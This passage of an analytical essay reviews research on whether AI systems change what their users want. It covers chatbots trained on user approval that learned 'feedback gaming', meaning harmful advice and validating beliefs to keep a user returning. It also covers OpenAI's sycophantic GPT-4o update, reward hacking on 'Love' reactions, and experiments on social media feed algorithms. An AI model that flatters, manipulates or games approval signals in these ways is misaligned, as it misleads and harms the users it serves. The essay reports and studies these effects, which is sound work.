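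Williams and colleagues call the behaviour "feedback gaming" rather than use the older term "feedback tampering", which they reserve for deeper and more lasting influence, such as a change in preferences or values. They add that one could also describe their settings in the mathematical terms of the 2024 theory, with a reward function that the machine modifies.

Whether the models manipulated anyone under the 2023 definition depends mainly on intent, since the incentive and the harm are clear. The researchers let one model write out its reasoning before it replied. It nearly always justified harmful advice as good for the user, though in one case it also wrote about validating a man's beliefs to keep him coming back. This is weak evidence of intent because a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it produces its answer.

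### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Real users encountered a milder version of the problem six months later. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, and soon found that the updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. The company changed the model's instructions late on 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

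OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) is the fuller of the company's two accounts. The update added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data from ChatGPT users. OpenAI still considered the signal useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but acknowledged that user feedback can favour agreeable answers. It believed the changes in the update had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. This was an early assessment, and changes to the model's memory and training data may also have contributed, so the episode does not isolate the effect of training on approval.

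OpenAI had tried the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company released the update based on the users' response. This is close to the situation in Russell's endnote on A/B testing.

OpenAI said in its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. That should help if users come to regret acting on flattery. But a model trained on a longer horizon can also get more reward by making its users easier to satisfy, as the Bob example in the 2024 theory showed. OpenAI's accounts include no measurements of whether the update changed what users wanted, and the model was fully available for only a few days.

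Other developers found cruder effects of the same kind. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes a model trained to earn "Love" reactions, which users had often given to messages such as "bye, sending love!" The share of its replies containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8% in the most strongly trained version. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) reports that people tend to press thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when pleasantries are common. It used predicted approval only to help rank candidate replies, not as a direct training target.

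### What conversations change in people

Experiments with human participants have since tested how agreeable chatbots affect their users. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that either tended to take their side or did not. On seven-point scales, people who talked to the agreeable version rated themselves about one point more in the right and about half a point less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its answers 9% higher, so training on those ratings would favour the chatbot that had made them surer they were right. The study measured participants' judgement and intentions about a single conflict, immediately after one conversation.

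A longer trial by Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, comes closer to measuring preferences. The researchers altered the internal activity of a language model to make it act warmer and more eager for a relationship, or colder and more formal. They assigned 2,028 British adults to talk to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. At the end, people who had used the warmer versions expressed a stronger desire for future AI companionship, by 5.8 points on a 100-point scale. In a parallel trial with 1,506 people who had only one conversation, warmth made no detectable difference a month later.

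Kirk and colleagues set the warmth by hand, so the study does not directly test training on approval, but it does show what such training might favour. In the first session, people found the warmer versions 11 points more engaging than the colder ones, but by the twentieth the gap had shrunk to 4. Early ratings would therefore have overstated how much people went on enjoying the warmer versions. People also grew sadder when conversations ended, although much of that increase came in the last week, when they were about to lose access. About 23% of participants showed a pattern of wanting the AI more while liking it less. The warmer versions brought no measurable benefit to emotional or social health.

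Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, worked with OpenAI and asked people directly whom they would choose to talk to about personal issues. People could choose both AI and a human. Participants used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days, and the analysis covers 981 of the 2,539 who enrolled. Among those assigned to personal topics, the share choosing AI rose from 31.6% to 43.2%, and the share choosing a human fell from 82.6% to 72.3%. Among those assigned to impersonal topics, the share choosing AI barely changed, from 20.2% to 19.0%. The groups started at different levels, but the difference remained after the researchers adjusted for this.

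This could be what Russell calls preference update, in which people learn what they already liked. In shorter experiments by the same team, a five-minute conversation raised people's opinion of how much emotional support AI could give. Someone who has always wanted a patient listener can learn that ChatGPT is one without her taste in listeners changing. The trial by Kirk and colleagues is harder to explain this way, because attachment grew while enjoyment of the warmer versions fell. Neither study can establish whether people's preferences changed, because both rely largely on self-reports.

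The size of the effect also depends on what people would otherwise have used. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) assigned 1,364 people to a sycophantic chatbot, a neutral one, a challenging one or none for three weeks. People generally preferred to take personal problems to friends and family. That preference was 0.37 points weaker on a seven-point scale with the sycophantic chatbot than with the neutral one, a small effect (0.19 standard deviations). People given the sycophantic chatbot reported lower satisfaction with their social lives but spent no less time with other people.

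These month-long studies took their main measurements while people were still using the chatbots or had just stopped. The best evidence on how long influence lasts comes from a study of deliberate persuasion, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026). Participants rated a British policy proposal before and after talking to an AI system instructed to change their minds. Five to ten months later, 2,782 of them rated it again. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points on a 100-point scale to 1.9, and that of human persuaders from 7.3 to an undetectable 0.4. In another experiment, one conversation raised donations to Save the Children by 21 pence out of a £1 bonus, but had no detectable effect on a new decision about four and a half months later.

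Most of the influence of one conversation therefore faded. Attitudes to a policy also mix beliefs with wants, and Hackenburg and colleagues found that an AI persuaded people mainly by making many factual claims, whether or not they were accurate. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) is closer to a study of basic wants, but its follow-up after about two weeks included only 47 people.

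### Whether an assistance game would have helped

None of these experiments trained a chatbot to solve an assistance game, so researchers can only argue about what such a chatbot would have done.

An assistant in an assistance game should at least have avoided the false bookings, because it would treat a thumbs-up only as evidence about the user's preferences, θ. It would get no reward for a lie that left the traveller without a ticket, however highly she rated it. The judge that Laidlaw and colleagues proposed for chatbots would also detect this lie. In a therapy conversation, an assistant that was uncertain whether a man wanted to smoke or to quit would have a reason to ask him, and his earlier attempts to quit would count as evidence.

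Asking people what they want is less useful when the machine has already influenced their answer. Uncertainty about a person's preferences, θ, gives the machine a reason to ask, but no reason to discount an answer that its own behaviour produced. That reason has to come from the human model, which is the designer's assumption about how preferences lead to behaviour.

Suppose Robbie thinks there is a 25% chance that Harriet would rather discuss her troubles with it than with a friend. After a month of warm evening conversations, Robbie asks which she prefers, and she chooses Robbie. If Robbie assumes that people answer correctly 90% of the time, regardless of what has happened to them, Bayes' rule raises the probability to 75%. Suppose instead that Robbie also allows for its own influence and predicts that, after such a month, 40% of people who really prefer a friend would choose Robbie. The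 same answer then raises the probability to only 43%, and Robbie has a reason to check what she said before the conversations began, or to ask again after a break.

The version of Robbie whose model leaves out its own influence is not necessarily scheming, since according to that model the conversations could not affect the user's answer. But developers might train many copies and keep those whose users seemed most satisfied, judged by the preferences Robbie had inferred. This would select for warmth, much as choosing copies by their thumbs-up ratings would.

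The human model could in principle include the AI's influence, and trials like those of Kirk and colleagues could supply some of the numbers. Their distinction between wanting and liking would make such a model harder to build. A machine that learned from how often Harriet came back might infer that she valued its company more each week, while one that learned from how much she enjoyed it might infer that she valued it less. A single fixed θ can fit both records only if the model also allows for habit.

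Even an accurate model of influence would only help Robbie work out what Harriet wants. If the month has really changed her and she now prefers Robbie, her answer is true. But a machine that assumes a fixed θ might treat it as a mistake and keep sending her to friends she no longer wants to call.

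## Studies of real users of social media feeds

Recommender systems have had far longer than chatbots to change their users. In 2019, Russell treated the resulting harm as a fact, and feeds became the standard example of AI that changes what people want. Researchers have since surveyed real users about their feeds and rearranged those feeds for weeks or months. Some studies measured what a feed shows, and others measured what people say they want from it or what they think after using it. Evidence that an algorithm promotes angry posts does not show that anyone's preferences changed, and an opinion changed by a feed may not last once the person stops seeing that feed.

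### What a feed shows people

Several members of Russell's circle audited Twitter in February 2023, before it became X. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) recruited 806 American users for *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*. Anca Dragan is a co-author, and Russell's research centre at Berkeley, the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), funded the work, according to the preprint.

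A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm chose for each participant. For comparison, the researchers took the ten newest tweets from accounts the participant followed, which is what a chronological feed would have shown. Participants then saw all the tweets in random order and answered questions about each one. The table gives the difference between the two feeds in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how much the answers vary.

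| Measure | Algorithm compared with chronological feed |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed in all tweets | +0.47 SD |
| Anger expressed in political tweets | +0.75 SD |
| Partisanship of political tweets | +0.24 SD |
| Anger that readers felt | +0.27 SD |
| Readers' feelings about their political opponents | −0.17 SD |
| Readers' wish to see such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 SD |
| Readers' wish to see such tweets, political tweets | −0.18 SD |

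The algorithm clearly favoured anger. Both feeds start from the accounts a person follows, so her choice of accounts cannot explain the whole difference between them. The audit may understate the algorithm's influence, because over the years the algorithm had helped determine whom people followed and what authors thought worth writing. But the readers' feelings in the table are reactions to single tweets, recorded moments after reading them.

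*Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023) used data on every active adult Facebook user in the United States in 2020. The median user got 50.4% of what she saw from friends, pages and groups that shared her politics, and 14.7% from those with opposing politics. Only about a fifth of users got more than three quarters of their feed from like-minded sources. Explicitly political posts made up 6.9% of the median user's feed. These figures do not isolate the algorithm's effect, because most people also choose friends who agree with them.

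The same difficulty arose with the older suspicion that YouTube's recommendations led people step by step to extreme videos. Later studies, which Milli and colleagues cite, found that viewers often reached extreme channels through subscriptions and links from other sites, so some of the demand already existed.

### What users said they wanted

Milli and colleagues asked participants, for each tweet they had read, whether they wanted Twitter to show them tweets like it. Overall, participants wanted the algorithm's tweets only slightly more than the chronological ones, and they wanted its political tweets less. Yet Twitter had found in its own experiments that people spent more time on the platform with the algorithm.

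A feed can serve people badly for years without changing what they want, and much of the evidence against feeds is of this kind. Somebody can stop to read an infuriating tweet, reply to it, and still wish she had never seen it. A system that treats every reply as approval will then get her preferences wrong. In the terms of the 2016 game, θ (what she wants) has not changed, and the error is in the assumed link between θ and behaviour.

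Asking people what they want also has problems. The researchers took the roughly twenty tweets that each participant had rated and built a new feed from the ten she said she valued most. The new feed was less angry and less partisan than Twitter's, but almost entirely because it left out tweets from her political opponents and tweets that attacked her own side. The share of tweets attacking her opponents stayed about the same. A variant that broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets greatly reduced the hostility without adding more tweets from her own side.

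This analysis was exploratory and had very few tweets to choose from, half of which Twitter had picked for engagement. Still, a feed that followed people's stated wishes might influence them too, by showing them less and less of what the other side thinks.

### Experiments on attitudes

To find out whether a feed changes people, researchers have to give similar people different feeds. Nyhan and colleagues did this on Facebook with the help of its owner, Meta, which had no right to block the results. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, paid people to use one of the two feeds X already offered. Two other teams used browser extensions to rearrange feeds without the platforms' cooperation: Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, and Stray,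 Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*.

| Platform and period | People | Length | Change to the feed | Main effect on attitudes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook, 2020 | 23,377 | Three months | A third less from like-minded sources | None detected |
| X, 2023 | 4,965 | About seven weeks | X's algorithm switched on or off | Views on current issues moved to the right when it was switched on |
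| X, 2024 | 1,256 | Ten days, seven of them with a changed feed | Hostile political posts moved down or up | Feelings about the other party about two degrees warmer or colder |
| Facebook, Reddit and X, 2024–25 | 9,386 | Six months | Five alternative rankings | Gap in feelings about the two parties 1.5 degrees smaller |

The degrees come from a "feeling thermometer", on which people rate a political party or its supporters from 0 (very cold) to 100 (very warm). Political scientists use it to measure affective polarisation, which is dislike of the other side rather than disagreement with it.

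In the Facebook experiment, the treated group got 36.2% of its feed from like-minded sources and the control group got 53.7%. After the election, the two groups did not differ measurably on any of eight attitudes, including affective polarisation and belief in false claims. Nyhan and colleagues could rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more. If attitudes follow a bell curve, an effect of that size would move someone from the 50th percentile to about the 55th.

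People in the treated group also engaged with like-minded posts at a higher rate once they saw fewer of them. Some simulations of recommenders assumed that tastes grow through exposure, which might suggest that the rate would fall. But the like-minded posts that people still saw after the demotion may have been the most appealing ones.

In a companion experiment, *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) switched Facebook and Instagram users from algorithmic to chronological feeds during the same election. People spent much less time on both platforms, and their feeds contained more political and untrustworthy content. Over three months, neither affective polarisation nor disagreement about issues changed significantly. For a while, these results looked like strong evidence against Russell's claim.

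### Switching the algorithm on

Gauthier and colleagues showed that this evidence is weaker than it looks, because taking an algorithm away from people who have used it for years does not show how it affected them when they started. In 2023 about a quarter of their participants were still using X's chronological feed, so the researchers could also study the effect of switching to the algorithmic feed.

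The researchers assigned everyone at random to one of the two feeds. Among the 1,206 people who had started on the chronological feed, those who switched to the algorithmic feed ended up 0.12 SD more conservative on an index of policy priorities and current events than those who stayed. They were also 5.5 percentage points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, and 7.4 points less likely to think well of Ukraine's president. Among those who had started on the algorithmic feed, switching to the chronological feed changed none of these views.

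Asking people to rank policy areas by importance comes closer to measuring what they want than most survey questions do. But someone may rank immigration higher because their feed has convinced them that more people are arriving, which is a change in belief rather than in preference. The experiment could not separate the two.

Neither switch affected party loyalty or affective polarisation. The shift in views seems to have come mainly from Republicans and independents, while Democrats hardly moved. On the Trump investigations, the effect was strongest for the opinions that fewest people held. Gauthier and colleagues take this as a sign that Trump's more loyal supporters were hardening their views. This pattern is closer than the average result to what Russell described, but the sample was too small to test such differences reliably.

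### Rearranging the posts

Piccardi and colleagues tested a narrower cause, exposure to political posts that are hostile to democracy or to the other party. They had a language model score political posts on eight signs of this hostility, such as support for political violence or opposition to any cooperation between the parties. Posts with at least four signs counted as hostile, and they made up about a tenth of an average participant's feed. The researchers' browser extension moved these posts far down the feed for some people and added more of them for others.

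In the final survey, the day after the experiment ended, people who had seen fewer hostile posts felt 2.11 degrees warmer towards the other party than their control group, and those who had seen more felt 2.48 degrees colder than theirs. The effects were similar in size and opposite in direction, which makes a fluke less likely, although the margin of error around each almost included zero. The extra posts also made people angrier and sadder while they scrolled, but that effect did not show up in the final survey. *Science* published the experiment in November 2025, and Stanford (2025) presented it as a step towards letting users control their own feeds.

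Jonathan Stray, a researcher at CHAI, led a larger test of the same idea. CHAI's *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2024) invited researchers to compete for $60,000 in prizes by submitting ranking algorithms that might be better for society. The challenge drew 21 entries. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, the first author of the 2016 paper on assistance games, was a judge and later helped write up the results.

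Stray and colleagues tested three rankings from the contest and two that they chose themselves:

- One moved up posts that showed qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning.
- Another did the same and also moved down insults and moral outrage.
- A third replaced political posts with ones that went against party stereotypes.
- A fourth replaced them with political posts that a language model expected both Republicans and Democrats to value.
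- The last added news from 95 credible outlets of varied political leanings.

Together, the five rankings reduced an index of affective polarisation by 0.027 SD. On the bell curve used above, that would move the person in the middle to about 51st place out of 100. The Facebook experiment does not contradict this result, because it could rule out only effects more than four times as large. All five rankings had an estimated effect in the same direction, but only two of the effects were statistically significant on their own. One of those two rankings added news, and the other moved outrage down and constructive posts up.

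The result is uncertain in other ways. Polarisation was one of ten main outcomes, and a test at the 5% level gives a false positive about one time in twenty when there is no real effect. Stray and colleagues found no effect on empathy for the other side, support for political violence, knowledge of the news or well-being. Part of the 1.5-degree change came from people feeling less warmly towards their own party. The extension worked only on desktop computers, although people do most of their scrolling on phones, so the same rankings might have a larger effect if a platform adopted them.

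Users also rated their experience of social media slightly worse, by 0.038 SD. The ranking that added news was among the best at reducing polarisation and among the worst for users' experience. The researchers had changed people in a way that they, and probably many of the participants, would call an improvement, but had given them a feed they liked less. Diana's AI trainer in the 2024 theory faces the same dilemma when it nudges her to exercise while she is tired, and better measurement would not resolve it.

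### Whether the changes last

None of these experiments measured what people wanted long after their feeds had returned to normal. Piccardi and colleagues waited one day. Nyhan and colleagues and Stray and colleagues both measured while the changed feeds were still running. When Stray and colleagues call their effect sustainable, they mean that a platform could keep the ranking in place indefinitely, not that the effect would last after the ranking was removed.

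The best evidence of a lasting effect concerns the accounts people follow. In the X experiment, people who switched to the algorithm became 3.7 percentage points more likely to follow conservative accounts. Gauthier and colleagues then worked out what each person's chronological feed would contain at the end of the study. The share of posts from conservative accounts was nine percentage points higher for people who had switched to the algorithm than for those who had not. Switching the algorithm off would not remove those posts, which could explain why people who stopped using it did not change their views.

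This explanation is plausible but not proven. People who had chosen the chronological feed were, on average, older and better educated than the others. The researchers adjusted for such differences but cannot rule out differences in personality.

If the explanation is right, an algorithm could influence someone for years by changing which accounts she follows, and so what she sees next, even if her underlying wants stayed the same and a few months with another list would change her thinking again. The list is part of the world, like the poster in the tea example, so it belongs to s in the 2016 game and not to θ. This distinction may be minor to somebody worried about elections, but it matters for assistance games because a model with fixed preferences can represent a change in the list but not a change in what she wants.

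Deeper changes may also take longer than any of these studies lasted. The University of St.Gallen, where one of the researchers works, suggests that opinions on current issues shift quickly while political identities may take much longer. The lack of change in party loyalty over seven weeks is therefore only weak evidence that it would stay the same over ten years.

### What would show that a system had learned to change its users

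Russell argued that algorithms learn to change people because changed people bring in more clicks. But a feed could move its users to the right, or make them dislike their political opponents, without having learned to change them for this reason. A system designed only to maximise today's replies will show an angry post if it gets a reply today, and any effect on the reader's politics is a by-product that doesn't help the system meet its goal. The owner of a platform could also favour one side deliberately.

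To show that a feed increases use by changing its users, researchers would first have to show that the changed users spend more time on it. A company could do this by adding one step to an ordinary A/B test. Suppose people spend 60 minutes a day with ranking A and 50 with ranking B. After three months, the company gives everyone ranking B and resets the accounts they follow. If both groups now spend 50 minutes, A was only the more attractive feed. If the group that had A spends 56 minutes and the other group spends 50, six of A's ten extra minutes came from changes in the users. Those six minutes might still reflect habit rather than a new preference.

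Researchers would also have to show that the system's training rewarded it for the change. They could train two otherwise identical copies of a recommender, one that stays with the same users and is rewarded for their later clicks, and one that moves to new users before its influence can increase its reward. Krueger and colleagues did something similar in simulation. If only the copy that stayed pushed people towards states in which they click more, the later reward would be the likely cause. Researchers might also be able to detect a system that plans ahead if it shows posts that do badly at first, as the simulated recommender of Kasirzadeh and Evans did.

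None of the field experiments did either of these things, and outsiders can hardly do them, since a browser extension cannot retrain a platform's algorithm. A few results bear on whether polarised users are more profitable, but they are mixed. The alternative rankings that Stray and colleagues tested cut daily use of Facebook by 0.37 minutes and of Reddit by 0.2 minutes, as one would expect if the companies had already tuned their feeds for engagement, but daily use of X rose by 0.32 minutes. Piccardi and colleagues found no significant change in time spent, likes or reposts when they removed most of the hostile posts. They also found that political posts got more engagement than other posts, but hostile political posts got no more than moderate ones.

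The mechanism also depends on how far ahead deployed systems optimize. Carroll and colleagues wrote in 2024 that most were myopic, optimizing only for the user's immediate response. Descriptions of Twitter and TikTok fit this account. In April 2023, Twitter ranked each tweet by predicting ten kinds of engagement, such as whether the user would reply or spend two minutes on it. TikTok reportedly predicted how long people would watch a video and whether they would like it or comment on it. These descriptions are more than three years old, so they may not reflect how either company ranks posts in 2026.

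The mechanism could still operate under myopic ranking, because platforms also use A/B tests to find the algorithms that keep users coming back, the route Russell's endnote described. This is the most credible form of his argument as applied to the feeds of the past decade, and the hardest for outsiders to check, because the evidence would be in companies' records of which versions they kept and why.

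### How well the 2019 claim holds up

The evidence for Russell's claim that feed algorithms change users' preferences is stronger than it was in 2023, when experiments on Facebook and Instagram found no detectable effect on political attitudes. Another study found that an engagement-based algorithm showed users angrier political posts than they wanted. In other experiments, switching to X's algorithmic feed changed users' views on current issues within two months, and reordering the posts in a feed changed how users felt about their political opponents.

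These experiments may also miss the largest effects. They change the feeds of a few thousand people while everyone else's stay the same, so they cannot detect what happens when politicians and journalists write for the algorithm, or when users influence one another. If ranking by engagement has made public debate angrier over fifteen years, the control groups have been exposed to that too.

The observed effects are small, which counts against his account, and some do not fit it. X's algorithm moved opinion in one direction rather than towards both extremes, and it did not change affective polarisation. The studies that did change affective polarisation used rankings that researchers had designed for that purpose, so they show that feeds can affect it but not that commercial feeds have increased it. All the participants were American, so this research provides no evidence for his remarks about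 the European Union and NATO.

Russell was therefore right that a feed built for engagement can shift its users' politics, at least on X in 2023. But he also stated as fact that algorithms learn to modify people to get more clicks later, and so far only simulations support that hypothesis.
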